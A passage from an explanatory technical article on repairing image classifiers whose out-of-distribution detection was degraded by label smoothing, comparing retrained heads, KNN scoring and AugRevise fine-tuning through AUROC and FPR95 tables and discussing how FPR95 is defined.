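On CIFAR-10, the repaired network beats the one trained on hard labels throughout. On ImageNet200, the new head recovers less than a third of the lost performance. Smoothing must have changed that encoder in a way that still affects a head trained on hard labels, even though the KNN score fell by only 0.3 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a new head will undo the effect of smoothing on every dataset.

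### A higher false-positive rate at the same AUROC

With MLS, the repaired ResNet-50 has about the same AUROC as v1 (83.08% against 83.02%) but a higher FPR95 (63.11% against 53.02%). The supplement doesn't specify which inputs are positive, so it is unclear which errors the FPR95 figures count.

Related papers don't settle the question. The paper tests its models on the OpenOOD benchmark, and *OpenOOD* treats known inputs as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey that Xiong and colleagues cite for their protocol, likewise defines the false-positive rate as the share of unseen inputs mistaken for known ones. But *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark that adopts OpenOOD's measures, treats unseen inputs as positive. It also sets the threshold where 95% of known data are correctly classified. These two statements are inconsistent, because if unseen inputs were positive,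 every detector would have a false-positive rate of 5% at that threshold. Only the evaluation code can show which definition produced the published rates.

Both versions are therefore worth translating into counts.

| Positive inputs | Threshold | v1 | v2 with retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Accepts 950 of 1,000 known images | Accepts 530 of 1,000 unseen images | Accepts 631 of 1,000 unseen images |
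| Unseen | Flags 950 of 1,000 unseen images | Flags 530 of 1,000 known images | Flags 631 of 1,000 known images |

The repaired model makes about 101 more mistakes per 1,000 images, whichever class counts as positive. If known inputs are positive, the extra mistakes are unseen images that receive a wrong label. If unseen inputs are positive, they are known images that the detector needlessly sends for review. The same uncertainty applies to the 32-percentage-point rise from v1 to the unrepaired v2.

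Separating near from far unseen classes shows where the extra mistakes occur.

| Model and score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, MLS | 76.46% | 89.58% | 67.84% | 38.20% |
| v2 with retrained head, MLS | 78.69% | 87.47% | 70.05% | 56.18% |
| v2, KNN | 70.76% | 89.07% | 73.48% | 36.71% |

FPR95 rises by 2 percentage points on near classes and by 18 on far ones. The retrained head with MLS is a better repair than KNN for near classes, where its AUROC is 7.9 points higher, but KNN is better for far classes, where its FPR95 is 19 points lower. A developer who expects both kinds could compute both scores and flag an input if either is low, but would have to set the two thresholds together to avoid rejecting too many known inputs.

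### When to retrain the whole network

Updating the encoder as well as the head can reduce the remaining mistakes. The table compares several ways of doing this for ResNet-50, again with MLS. AugRevise is the mixup-based recipe designed to improve detection.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2, head only, 15 passes | 80.31% | 78.69% | 87.47% | 70.05% | 56.18% |
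| v2, whole network, 15 passes | 80.08% | 78.47% | 88.98% | 70.74% | 45.45% |
| v2, AugRevise, 10 passes | 79.86% | 79.33% | 89.88% | 66.17% | 41.85% |
| From scratch, AugRevise, 100 passes | 77.70% | 79.23% | 90.30% | 62.37% | 35.74% |

Xiong and colleagues describe the gain from fine-tuning the whole network as marginal or absent. This is true of AUROC, but FPR95 on far classes fell by almost 11 percentage points. On a Swin transformer, however, fine-tuning the whole network gave an AUROC about 3.5 points lower than retraining the head, on both near and far classes. Fine-tuning the whole network is therefore risky unless the developer can test the result on unseen classes.

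Ten passes with AugRevise gave nearly the same AUROC as training from scratch, and higher accuracy. The network trained from scratch had the lowest false-positive rates. It may have been less accurate because it was trained for only 100 passes, compared with 600 for the original v2 weights.

Full retraining is warranted if the repaired model still makes too many mistakes at the threshold it will use and neither KNN nor GEN fixes this. It also makes sense for a detector that depends on NNGuide, which reached 87.17% after training from scratch with AugRevise but only 77.54% with a retrained head. In both cases, retraining requires the original training images or a good substitute.

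The skin tool's developers have their own photographs and only five classes, so retraining with hard labels may take less effort than diagnosing and repairing the old network. If they start from downloaded v2 weights, they have to train a new five-class head anyway and can use hard labels for it.
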